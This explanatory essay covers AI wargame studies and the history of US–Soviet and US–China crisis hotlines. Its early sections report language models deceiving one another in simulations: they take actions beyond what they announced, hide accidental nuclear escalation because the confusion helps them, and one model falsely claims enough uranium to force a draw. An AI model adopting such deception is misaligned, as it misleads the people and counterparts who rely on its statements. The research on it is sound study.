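GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Payne counted a match when the action fell within 50 points of the announcement on a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. That margin is generous at the lower end, where a formal protest scores 3 and a border incursion 50, so announcing a protest and then sending troops across the border would count as a match.

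Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when they scored below 200. Above that level, most of its actions went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later. The scoring may explain part of the pattern, since the options' scores are close together below 200 and far apart above it.

The models learned to discount each other's statements. They rated Gemini's recent announcements highly credible only 21% of the time, compared with about half the time for the other two models' announcements. After GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, Claude called it a systematic bluffer. Rivals de-escalated on the next turn in response to only 77 of 285 conditional threats (27%). Payne doesn't give the rate for turns without a threat, so the threats may have had no effect.

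One game with a 20-turn limit shows the danger of discounting a rival's messages. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 threatened a nuclear attack but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19, it announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action. Gemini had decided that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted a conventional offensive. The game's accident rule then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2's last announcement was true, and Gemini couldn't see it until the turn was over. Gemini might have dismissed the warning even if it had seen it earlier.

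### Deadlines, concessions and accidents

Twelve of the games had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight deadline games. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. In one winner-take-all contest over minerals, it reasoned on the last turn that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat." Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of its six deadline games.

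The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate. In one scenario, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation, which is close to Schelling's description of the worst kind of crisis. Payne acknowledges this problem but thinks time pressure explains most of the change.

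At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives that figure for nuclear threats, and the study itself gives it for both threats and tactical use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating GPT-5.2's extreme choices.

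No model chose any of the eight listed concessions. One of these was to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire, the closest thing in the game to an offer of talks. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they regard any concession as fatal to their reputation. A simpler explanation lies in the rules. On each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. A side that proposed a ceasefire would usually lose territory, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would bargain if a compromise could benefit them.

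The accident rule tested whether a leader would admit a mistake. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their rivals about the accidents, but no model told them. Some reasoned that the confusion helped them, because the rival might think they were more willing to take risks than they were. The rivals blamed the accidents on aggression or dishonesty.

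An incident channel would give a government a quick way to explain an accident, but these models could already explain their accidents and did not. The sender had no evidence to offer with an admission, so the recipient would have had only the sender's word. A channel that also carried evidence might have made honesty more attractive, though a leader who gains by seeming reckless could still prefer silence.

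### Adding and removing a channel

Payne's models could always make announcements, so his games can't show what difference the announcements made. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested this directly with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In each period, two players choose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. For each player, the best outcome is attacking a peaceful rival, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack and being attacked while doing nothing. The players don't know how many periods there will be. In one version, each player can also post public messages, which the other reads from the next period on.

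War broke out in 52 of 80 games without messages (65%) and in 34 of 80 with them (42.5%). The rate fell by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini, 40 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5. Claude never started a war in either version. In a third version, the players could not exchange messages and knew that the game would last exactly ten periods. All 80 games ended in war, and 60 of the wars began in the first period.

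The timing of the wars doesn't support Chupilkin's view that messages reduced war by helping the players build trust. Of the 34 wars in games with messages, 33 began in the first period, before anyone could read a message. Among games with no war in the first period, war broke out later in 1 of 29 without messages and 1 of 47 with them. The players apparently became more peaceful because they knew a channel existed. The mention of messages in the prompt may have made them think of cooperation, or they may have expected later messages to make peace easier to maintain. In the second case, a hotline could help before anyone uses it.

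The channel also did little to protect players who were exposed to attack. The number of games in which both sides attacked at once fell from 27 to 7, but the number in which one side attacked a peaceful rival rose from 25 to 27. In some games GPT-5 proposed a rule that anyone planning to attack should announce it one turn in advance, but a player who wanted to surprise its rival would ignore the rule.

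In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play 19,200 ten-round games. In half of the games, players read each other's non-binding, one-sentence messages before they acted. The games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, to one in which the players' interests align. Some prompts described the game as international relations. With messages, players earned 0.4 to 1.0 points more per round, depending on the game, on a scale where the best outcome was worth 5.

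The share of rounds in which a player switched its choice also fell, from 64% to 19%. Most of that drop came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which alternated between the two options almost every round when they had no messages. Governments don't behave like that, so the finding is better evidence about small models than about diplomacy. The effect of a message also depended on what its sender had just done, which is probably true in diplomacy too.

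Newer models send many messages but rarely agree to stop fighting. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, play 54 matches of a war game in which each side tries to destroy the other's base, usually by building a nuclear bomb. The models exchanged 1,804 free messages but accepted only 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace offers. A ceasefire stops conventional attacks for three turns but doesn't stop either side from finishing and launching its bomb. It therefore favors whichever side is closer to a bomb, so a model has good reason to suspect that the other side is proposing one to stall. Leaders in an AI race would face the same problem if they agreed to stop attacking each other's data centers but kept training their systems.

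The scoring explains why the models turned down peace. A win is worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a defeat 0, so a model should accept a draw only if its chance of winning is below one third. Both models can be below one third only if the chance that both lose is above one third, and none of the 54 matches ended with both losing. In Fearon's example, a peaceful bargain always exists because both sides lose something by fighting. In these matches, fighting doesn't reduce the winner's score, so there is usually no peace that suits both sides, and more messages wouldn't create one.

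In the one match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb, and would win unless GLM accepted a draw. DeepSeek actually had 24. GLM had 11, couldn't check the claim, and accepted. DeepSeek could probably have launched a turn or so later and won, which would have earned it more points than the draw.

### An AI Russia that was hard to read

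In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute, which had run the earlier exercise with a GPT-4 council, used AI as the opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how 15 defense attachés and other senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0 playing Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norway's economic zone near the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect it, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged video of the boarding. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone", citing a maritime treaty. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty provides for no such zones.

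The attachés couldn't tell what Russia wanted, which made it harder to plan a response. Real officials have that trouble too, but a real rival has aims to discover. Wolfe traces the problem partly to the prompt, which gave the AI no clear goal and didn't ask it to explain why it preferred one action to another. The AI once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which reviewers couldn't connect to any Russian objective. It may have included the proposal only to make its list of measures look complete, but a diplomat might have spent hours deciding whether it was a sincere opening or a stalling tactic.

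The AI never proposed direct contact between heads of state, although reviewers considered such personal and often coercive contact typical of Russia in a crisis, so the exercise did not test how allies would respond to a call from the Kremlin. Its clearest lesson is that organizers who want to use an AI to test how people interpret a rival's messages need to give the AI a hidden objective beforehand, so that they can check whether the players identified it.

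### Can models stand in for leaders?

The AI Russia never made a nuclear threat, while at least one side did in every one of Payne's games. The models were different, but so were the instructions, since Payne's rules rewarded escalation and the Russian prompt penalized it. The language of the prompt also matters. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), where models advise the only nuclear-armed country in a war, some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

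*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. More runs would average out that variation, but some tendencies were consistent. Seven of the eight models were most likely to recommend nuclear threats or use when advising North Korea. A result from Payne's fictional countries might therefore change if the same models played Washington and Beijing.

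Models may also be imitating what they have read, which includes Cold War strategy and presumably a lot of fiction about nuclear war. When Chupilkin told Gemini that the game would last ten periods, it wrote that it would use backward induction, the textbook method of reasoning from the last move to the first, and concluded that it should attack at once. If a model has learned a theory, its behaving as the theory predicts is little independent evidence for the theory. Payne replies that each model played both countries and that the same Cold War setting produced very different behavior. So the setting didn't dictate the results, but the models could still have been imitating different parts of the same literature.

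Newer models have replaced the three Payne tested. He saw similar personalities in an earlier generation of models, which suggests that some traits carry over between generations. But GPT-5.2 went from the most passive player to a frequent winner when the scenarios changed, so a model's record in one kind of crisis is a poor predictor of how it will act in another.

The best argument for using models is speed. Chupilkin ran 160 games to compare play with and without messages. Human players would need about 14 years to play that many at the pace of Intelligence Rising, which took almost four years to run 43. Payne argues that researchers could use models to explore crisis communication, as long as they check the results against what is known about people. They could vary whether a message arrives before or after the rival moves, whether a report of an accident includes evidence, and how long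 a reply takes, then try the most promising versions with officials. Games between models can also show that a rule is easy to exploit, as Ricci's ceasefire is, which would be useful to know before governments sign an agreement.

Models are less useful for estimating how often real leaders would believe each other. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack it. If so, a channel that fails between two models might work between two frightened people, and researchers who rejected every design that failed with models could reject a good one.

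How models handle messages also matters outside simulations. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles but that strategists already use such systems for advice. A model that treats confusion over an accident as useful might advise a president not to call the other leader.

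## The Moscow–Washington hotline in real crises

In October 1962, John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev felt the fear that Payne thinks language models may lack, but they had no quick way to reach each other. On October 26, Khrushchev sent a long message suggesting terms for ending the Cuban missile crisis. Washington took more than 12 hours to process it, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). Before Kennedy replied, Moscow radio broadcast a harsher message demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or his colleagues had overruled him.

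On the evening of October 27, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He told Dobrynin that the missiles in Turkey would be gone in four or five months, provided Moscow never described their removal as part of a deal. He also wanted an answer by the next day and warned that the president was under pressure to use force. Dobrynin later recalled that a Western Union messenger on a bicycle collected the embassy's coded telegrams.

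Khrushchev announced the next day, again by radio, that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Soviet accounts indicate that he had already proposed this to his colleagues when Dobrynin's report reached them, so the back channel probably made his decision easier but did not cause it. When Khrushchev then put the Turkish promise in a letter, Robert Kennedy refused to keep the letter. The United States still removed its missiles from Turkey by the following spring. Khrushchev had relied on a promise he could never prove, when both leaders badly wanted a way out.

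### A text line between two staffs

Miller counts the two governments' inability to communicate in moments of danger among the glaring weaknesses the crisis exposed. They agreed in Geneva in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened on August 30. It was a teletype line, with a machine at each end that printed typed messages. The American machine was in the Pentagon. The specialist blog post *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012) explains that the link never carried speech, although films show it as a red telephone on the president's desk.

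Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. Text gave leaders time to consult advisers and avoided interpreters' mistakes in tense conversations. It also left an exact record, so historians can follow the 1967 crisis almost minute by minute. Staff at both ends sent regular test messages, but until June 1967 the governments used the line only once a year, to exchange New Year's greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a page about the attack on an American ship that year.

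### Twenty messages in six days

On June 5, 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Within hours the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asked President Lyndon Johnson over the hotline to use his influence on Israel. The State Department's *Editorial Note* about that morning calls this the first substantive message on the line and counts 20 messages between the two men before the war ended on June 10.

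Neither side had much practice with the hotline. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, learned that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and had to have the line extended to the White House. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, helped Johnson with the exchange and described it the following year in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Soviets asked more than once when the president would be at the machine. The American operators didn't know how to address Kosygin, so they asked their counterparts in Moscow, who suggested "Comrade Kosygin." Johnson's first message began that way, and the Russians wondered whether he was mocking them.

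Events the next day showed that a hotline is of little help to a government that is slow to decide. Johnson proposed that Moscow support a UN resolution calling for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal behind the old armistice lines. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. In the meantime, his UN ambassador accepted a ceasefire with no withdrawal, which suited Israel better. Thompson thought Washington would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal. He said the Soviets had a communications problem within their own government.

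Johnson also used the line to object to false accusations from Cairo and the Soviet press that the United States was taking part in the fighting (*Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*). Moscow probably already knew they were false. A partly censored report that reached Johnson on June 8 suggests that the Soviets had been tracking American and British forces and knew their aircraft had stayed out of the war. On June 10 Johnson asked Kosygin to state the facts publicly, but Kosygin's next message ignored the request.

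### Explaining the planes sent to the Liberty

On June 8, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American ship off the Egyptian coast. The American fleet in the Mediterranean sent eight armed aircraft toward the ship. Moscow could easily have taken warplanes heading for Egypt as proof that the United States was joining the war after all. Johnson used the hotline to explain the flight to Kosygin, and this is the most famous example of a hotline preventing a misunderstanding.

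Telegrams and messages reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* make it possible to reconstruct the morning. The fleet dated its telegrams in Greenwich time, four hours ahead of Washington.

| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:39 | The fleet commander authorizes the pilots to use force to protect the ship |
| 10:15 | An American official telephones the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington to say that the planes are coming to investigate |
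| 10:40 | The fleet commander orders the planes to return |
| 10:45 | The Pentagon receives Israel's admission that it attacked by mistake |
| 11:17 | Johnson's hotline message to Kosygin leaves Washington |
| 11:24 | Moscow receives it |
| 12:23 | Kosygin's acknowledgment reaches Washington |

Johnson told Kosygin that investigation was "the sole purpose" of the flight. This was not quite accurate, because the pilots' orders allowed them to destroy an attacker if necessary, though not to chase one toward land. The message was also out of date, since the fleet commander had ordered the planes back 37 minutes before it was sent. The Soviet embassy had received the same explanation by telephone an hour earlier.

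The message was still useful. Thompson called it a very successful use of the line and said it made a big impression on the Russians. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president that this was one reason the link existed. Kosygin wrote back that he had passed the information to President Nasser of Egypt, whose forces were the most likely to fire on the planes. Nothing in these documents indicates that the Soviets had misread the flight before they heard from Johnson. The message guarded against a possible mistake and added the president's personal authority to what a diplomat had already said.

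Israel's message arguably mattered more that morning, because until it arrived Washington didn't know who had attacked the ship. An Israeli military spokesman gave the apology to the American naval attaché in Tel Aviv, who sent it on, so the attaché's office served as an incident channel. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Israeli ambassador that the speed of the notice "may have avoided very serious consequences."

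Washington believed at once that Israel was responsible, since a government would have no reason to confess falsely to attacking a friend's warship, but it was much slower to believe that the attack was a mistake. Two days later, an American diplomatic note called the attack "quite literally incomprehensible" because the ship was flying its flag in broad daylight. On the same day, Rostow sent Johnson intercepted Israeli communications that suggested honest confusion about the ship's identity. The same doubt about intent arose in Hoover's Taiwan Strait game after the players' AI fired on Chinese boats. In 1967, suspicion remained even though the two governments were friendly, Israel apologized within hours, and the United States had its own evidence.

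### "Including military"

By June 10, Israel had defeated Egypt and Jordan and was advancing into Syria. Kosygin wrote that if the fighting did not stop within a few hours, Moscow would adopt an "independent decision" that might lead to a clash and a grave catastrophe. He said Moscow's steps would include military action. Thompson checked that the word "military" was in the Russian text.

According to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, Kosygin's ultimatum left Moscow at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, and Johnson had it by 9:05. The two leaders then exchanged five more messages, the last at 11:58. If messages had moved as slowly as they did in October 1962, the deadline would have passed before anyone in Washington had read the ultimatum. The hotline was fast enough to make a short ultimatum practical and to give Johnson time to answer it.

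Johnson's advisers worried that Moscow might be testing him and that too polite an answer would look like retreat, which is how the China team in the GPT-4 exercise interpreted requests for talks. Johnson still answered calmly. He explained that Washington had already pressed Israel to stop and that Israel had promised to. He asked Kosygin to press Syria, which the United States had no way to reach.

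While Johnson was out of the room, McNamara asked whether to turn the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean, and Johnson agreed when he came back. The written order described the move as precautionary and instructed commanders not to sail too far east. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said that Soviet submarines watching the fleet would report the turn to Moscow right away, according to his later account in Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*. Johnson never mentioned the ships in his polite hotline messages, so Kosygin presumably learned of them from his own navy.

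Kosygin and Johnson also gave conflicting accounts of the fighting. Kosygin replied that Israel was attacking toward Damascus with tanks and aircraft, and that he had constant contact with the city. Johnson answered that Israel had categorically denied any such advance. Johnson's advisers suspected that Kosygin was right, and Helms tried to find out through friendly embassies in Damascus. Nicholas Katzenbach, Rusk's deputy, warned the Israeli ambassador that his government's report of a ceasefire had better be true, "or our credibility with the Russians would suffer." Johnson could pass on a false statement in good faith because his information came from an ally with reasons to distort it.

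The shooting stopped that day, with Israeli forces well short of Damascus. Kosygin's threat probably contributed a little, because Katzenbach left the meeting in the Situation Room to press the Israeli ambassador. But almost six hours before the threat arrived, Israel's foreign minister had told the Americans that a ceasefire was a few hours away. The tension in the room eased when the televised Security Council debate showed that Israel had accepted the UN's arrangements. It is unclear from the American documents whether the fleet restrained Moscow or Moscow never meant to act.

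A lower-level conversation in New York was clearer than the hotline message. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat, told his American counterpart that Moscow would have to respond if Israel took Damascus. He seemed worried, and the American thought he wanted to avoid a superpower confrontation. In the hotline message, Kosygin had threatened action unless all fighting stopped, without saying what Moscow would not tolerate.

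### Pressure over Pakistan, 1971

In December 1971, India invaded East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and President Richard Nixon feared that it would go on to attack West Pakistan. The Soviet Union was India's main backer. Nixon used the hotline to press the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to restrain India, and warned that time was short. He also sent an aircraft carrier group toward the Bay of Bengal.

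Moscow replied that India had no intention of attacking West Pakistan. The White House suspected that the Soviets were stalling while India finished its campaign in the east. Both could have been true, since India captured Dhaka within days and then offered a ceasefire in the west. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later credited American pressure with saving West Pakistan. He could be right only if India had planned a larger attack, and historians still dispute whether it had. The hotline message gave the Soviets another reason to urge restraint on India, which may already have intended to hold back.

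### October 1973, and the letter that came by ambassador

Accounts of the hotline often include the American nuclear alert of October 1973, near the end of another war between Israel and its neighbors. The superpowers used the line that month, but the letter that led Washington to raise its alert arrived by another route. The table sorts the main messages by route.

| Date | Message | Route |
|---|---|---|
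| October 20 | Brezhnev writes to Nixon while Kissinger is in Moscow to negotiate a ceasefire | Ambassador Dobrynin hands it to Kissinger's deputy |
| October 23 | Brezhnev protests that Israel has broken the ceasefire | Hotline |
| October 24 | Brezhnev proposes a joint force and says Moscow may otherwise act alone | Dobrynin to Kissinger |
| October 25 | Nixon's answer, after the alert has begun | Through Dobrynin |
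| After October 26 | Brezhnev and Nixon discuss the ceasefire and supplies for a trapped Egyptian army | Hotline |

The evidence for the routes comes from notes on the documents. A heading on Brezhnev's October 23 *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* marks it as a hotline message that reached Washington at 12:36 p.m. The source note on his October 24 *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* places it among the papers of the Dobrynin–Kissinger channel and does not mark it as a hotline message. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, also lists the hotline protest separately from the letter that prompted the alert.

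Brezhnev was trying to correct a fact when he protested on October 23. Nixon replied 34 minutes later that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire, though he promised to insist that Israel respect it. This was misleading at best, because Kissinger had given Israel what the National Security Archive calls a "virtual green light" to violate the truce, and Israeli troops were surrounding Egypt's Third Army. By blaming the wrong side, Nixon's prompt reply may have alarmed Moscow more than a slow one would have. The next evening Brezhnev sent the letter about acting alone.

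Most of that letter proposed joint action by the two superpowers, which Brezhnev said would be a good example of cooperation for peace. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the letter was one of the most serious challenges ever made by a Soviet leader to an American president. Nixon, in memoirs quoted by Nixon Foundation (2014), called it a scarcely veiled threat and said he had wanted a firm reaction. In Fearon's terms, American officials wanted a costly signal because they thought words would not be enough. They raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, that night.

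Brezhnev had asked for an immediate and clear reply. In a telephone call afterward, whose transcript the National Security Archive has published, Dobrynin complained that the Americans had kept him waiting for five hours, telling him that a reply was coming but never mentioning the alert. He said it would have been easiest to call him and explain that the president felt strongly and would have to act if Moscow persisted. Brezhnev would then have answered, he said, and matters would have taken a natural course. A faster hotline would not have helped, because Washington could have explained its position to Dobrynin at any moment and chose not to.

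In *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, the historian Sergey Radchenko (2018) argues that the Americans misjudged the Soviets that month. He cites newly declassified evidence that Soviet conduct was "simply a case of bad crisis management" and not an attempt to undermine American influence. If he is right, the alert responded to a plan that Moscow did not have, and the two governments misunderstood each other while exchanging messages every day.

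The danger passed for reasons that had little to do with either channel. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, stopped asking for American and Soviet troops and accepted a UN force instead. William Quandt (2023), who ran the Middle East office of the National Security Council for most of that month, points out that Arab documents on the war are much less complete than American and Israeli ones. Sadat's reasons are therefore harder to establish than Kissinger's.

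After the alert, Nixon and Brezhnev used the hotline to bargain. The State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* prints another hotline message from Brezhnev after its October 26 papers. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to raise with Israel the matter of food, medicine and blood for the Egyptian soldiers, and to try to answer by late afternoon. Israel let supplies through after heavy American pressure. Both leaders had already stepped back from confrontation, and this modest, practical exchange helped keep the ceasefire going.

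### A false answer about Afghanistan, and the minor uses

The leaders also exchanged hotline messages in 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus. During Ronald Reagan's presidency, the Soviets used the line to ask about events in Lebanon, and the Americans used it to comment on the situation in Poland. Little about these exchanges is public, and no one has shown that they changed the course of events.

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in late December 1979 and killed its president, Hafizullah Amin. President Jimmy Carter sent his protest over the hotline. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited the troops to protect it from outside threats. Carter told a television interviewer that this was obviously false, because the Soviets had killed the man who had supposedly invited them.

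The exchange did not ease the crisis. Brezhnev had decided on the invasion before Carter wrote, and Carter could not reverse it by message. The lie did hurt the Soviets' standing with Carter, who said that the week had changed his opinion of them drastically. He soon restricted grain sales, shelved an arms control treaty and called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, though he would probably have done most of this over the invasion alone. Still, lying on the hotline carried some risk, because Carter could check the message and quote it in public.

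### Satellites, faxes and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The original cable ran from Washington through London and Scandinavia to Moscow, and accidents sometimes cut it. A Finnish farmer once plowed it up. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links, which came into service later in the decade. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, fax machines replaced the teletypes in 1988, allowing leaders to send maps and charts. Email replaced fax in 2008.

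On the same day in 1971, the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized event that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to use the hotline in urgent cases. The agreement did not always lead to a call. On November 9, 1979, someone mistakenly fed a training exercise into American warning computers, which showed a large Soviet missile attack. American officers found the mistake within minutes. Brezhnev learned of the alert and complained to Carter several days later in a letter that Dobrynin delivered.

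The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988, took over most routine notices, including advance notice of missile launches and the inspection and data notices that arms control treaties require. Since 2013 they have also been able to exchange messages about cyberattacks. The Obama administration used that channel in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election, and officials later disagreed about whether the warning had any effect.

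Routine traffic keeps the equipment and the staff in working order. It also builds the kind of record that Shugart wanted for drones, because an officer who has received hundreds of accurate launch notices has some reason to believe the next one. But a notice helps only if it reaches the person watching the radar. In January 1995, Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian warning crews. They reported a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on for the first time. A better-designed channel would have reached the warning crews, who were several levels below the leaders.

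### Did it prevent anything?

In the 2021 journal version of his study, Miller calls hotlines "an insurance policy worth having" and a cheap precaution. Thompson and Rostow made the stronger claim that the line prevented a misreading in 1967, as its builders had intended.

The sceptics reply that leaders seldom used the hotline, that its main value was as a symbol of their wish to avoid war, and that it worked only when both sides already wanted restraint. The last point is close to the Chatham House conclusion that Miller himself quotes. Taylor and Bean (2022) make a different criticism in *Close Calls*, arguing that scholars have not examined what "communication" by hotline is supposed to mean. They find competing ideas of it in the institutions' own accounts. In the 1967 messages, for example, Kosygin wanted Johnson at the machine in person, as if the two men were meeting, while Johnson's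 side treated each message as a document for a committee to draft.

Leaders went long periods between crises without using the hotline, but they also used it heavily at times, exchanging 20 messages in one six-day period. Frequency of use is a poor measure of the hotline's value because it was meant for emergencies.

The cases fit the claim about restraint well. In 1967 and late October 1973, both leaders wanted the fighting to stop, and the hotline helped them arrange it. In December 1979, one leader did not want it to stop, and the hotline achieved nothing. The hotline is still useful despite this limit, because leaders who want peace can end up in a war by mistake. It was meant to help them, and it could not be expected to dissuade a government intent on war.

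The evidence that the hotline corrected a dangerous false belief is weaker than its reputation suggests. The Liberty message is the closest case, but the Soviets already had the explanation and had shown no sign of alarm. Real misreadings occurred on other occasions, when nobody used the line. American officials misjudged Brezhnev's letter in October 1973. In the autumn of 1983, Soviet fear of an American attack was high, and in September a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles. No published record shows that either leader sent a hotline message about it. A leader who has misread a rival usually doesn't know it, and so has no reason to ask.

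Simulations could also, in principle, fill a gap in the historical record. When a message prevents a misunderstanding, nothing happens afterward, so historians have little to study, and nobody can rerun June 1967 without a hotline. Telephone calls to the Soviet embassy and conversations at the UN carried much of the same content that week, which suggests that losing the hotline would have mattered less than Thompson thought. But Chupilkin's models became more peaceful as soon as they knew a channel existed, before anyone had sent a message. If leaders react the same way, the hotline could have done some good in the years when it carried only New Year's greetings.

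Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors, has looked at hotlines as a way to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. Founders Pledge's *Call Me Maybe* describes itself as a summary of a "shallow investigation" and a rough attempt, which is a fair label given how few cases there are. The argument for spending money on them resembles Miller's insurance policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a nuclear war by misunderstanding is 1 in 1,000, that such a war would kill 100 million people, and that a hotline removes 5% of the danger. The line then saves

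100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5,000

lives a year on average, for the price of some equipment and two small staffs. The estimate depends on the 5% being positive. A line that also makes quick ultimatums easier, or carries a reassuring answer that turns out to be false, as Nixon's did on October 23, 1973, could cancel part of the gain. Six or seven recorded crises are too few to measure an effect that small in either direction.

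## The lines between Washington and Beijing, and the AI incident channel of 2026

After decades of exchanging hotline messages with Moscow, American officials expected a rival to treat an urgent message as urgent. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, suspect this expectation explains some of Washington's frustration with Beijing. They review the lines the two governments have set up since 1998 and find that China willingly negotiates them but rarely uses them once a crisis begins.

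### The lines that exist

In April 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and the Chinese foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, announced a secure telephone link between the two presidents. Three months earlier the two countries had signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), under which officers from both sides hold regular talks about safety at sea and in the air.

The Defense Telephone Link connects senior defense officials. American officials proposed it in the early 2000s, Beijing agreed in February 2008, and the two sides added video in 2015. Callers must give 48 hours' notice, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a post by Elmgren and Koh for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. That is far longer than Johnson and Kosygin's most dangerous exchange in June 1967, which took a little over three hours.

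The governments also promised in 2014 to notify each other of major military activities, and in 2016 they opened a hotline on cybercrime. New agreements tend to follow periods of tension. Talks on the presidential link began after a 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. The two governments agreed on the defense link after a year in which China destroyed a satellite in a missile test and turned American warships away from Hong Kong ahead of a storm. In November 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met his Chinese counterpart and announced new military channels, which Freeman and McFarland call a ritual. They think Beijing values the negotiations as a way to repair relations, whatever happens to the line afterward.

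### What happened when Americans called

The table lists the cases that Freeman and McFarland describe.

| Date | Crisis | Attempted contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry in Beijing | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
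| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | American sailors radio the vessel | The crew acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| Autumn 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley calls his counterpart on the defense link | Milley reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
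| February 2023 | The US Navy shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin calls on the defense link | Beijing refuses the call |

Accounts of the 2001 Hainan collision differ. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after it, as they had after the Belgrade bombing, while Freeman and McFarland describe a ministry that took 12 hours to return an ambassador's call. Both could be true, but a slow ministry is a different problem from a president who doesn't take calls.

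Freeman and McFarland place only two of the six contacts on the Defense Telephone Link, the successful call in 2020 and the refused one in 2023. The table therefore mostly shows how Beijing handles any contact during a crisis. Better equipment would have made little difference in 1999, when Jiang knew that Clinton was calling. The list probably leaves out some successful contacts, because routine calls don't make news the way refused ones do.

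### Why Beijing doesn't pick up

Many Americans think China withholds contact as punishment. Elmgren and Koh write that China cancelled several military dialogues in retaliation for Pelosi's visit and left the defense link idle as part of a broader show of displeasure. After the balloon incident, Victor Cha of CSIS told The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that it was worrying to see Beijing reject channels that could stop something dangerous from getting out of control. The Chinese defense ministry explained that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, which partly supports the idea of contact withheld as punishment because it makes contact a reward for good behavior.

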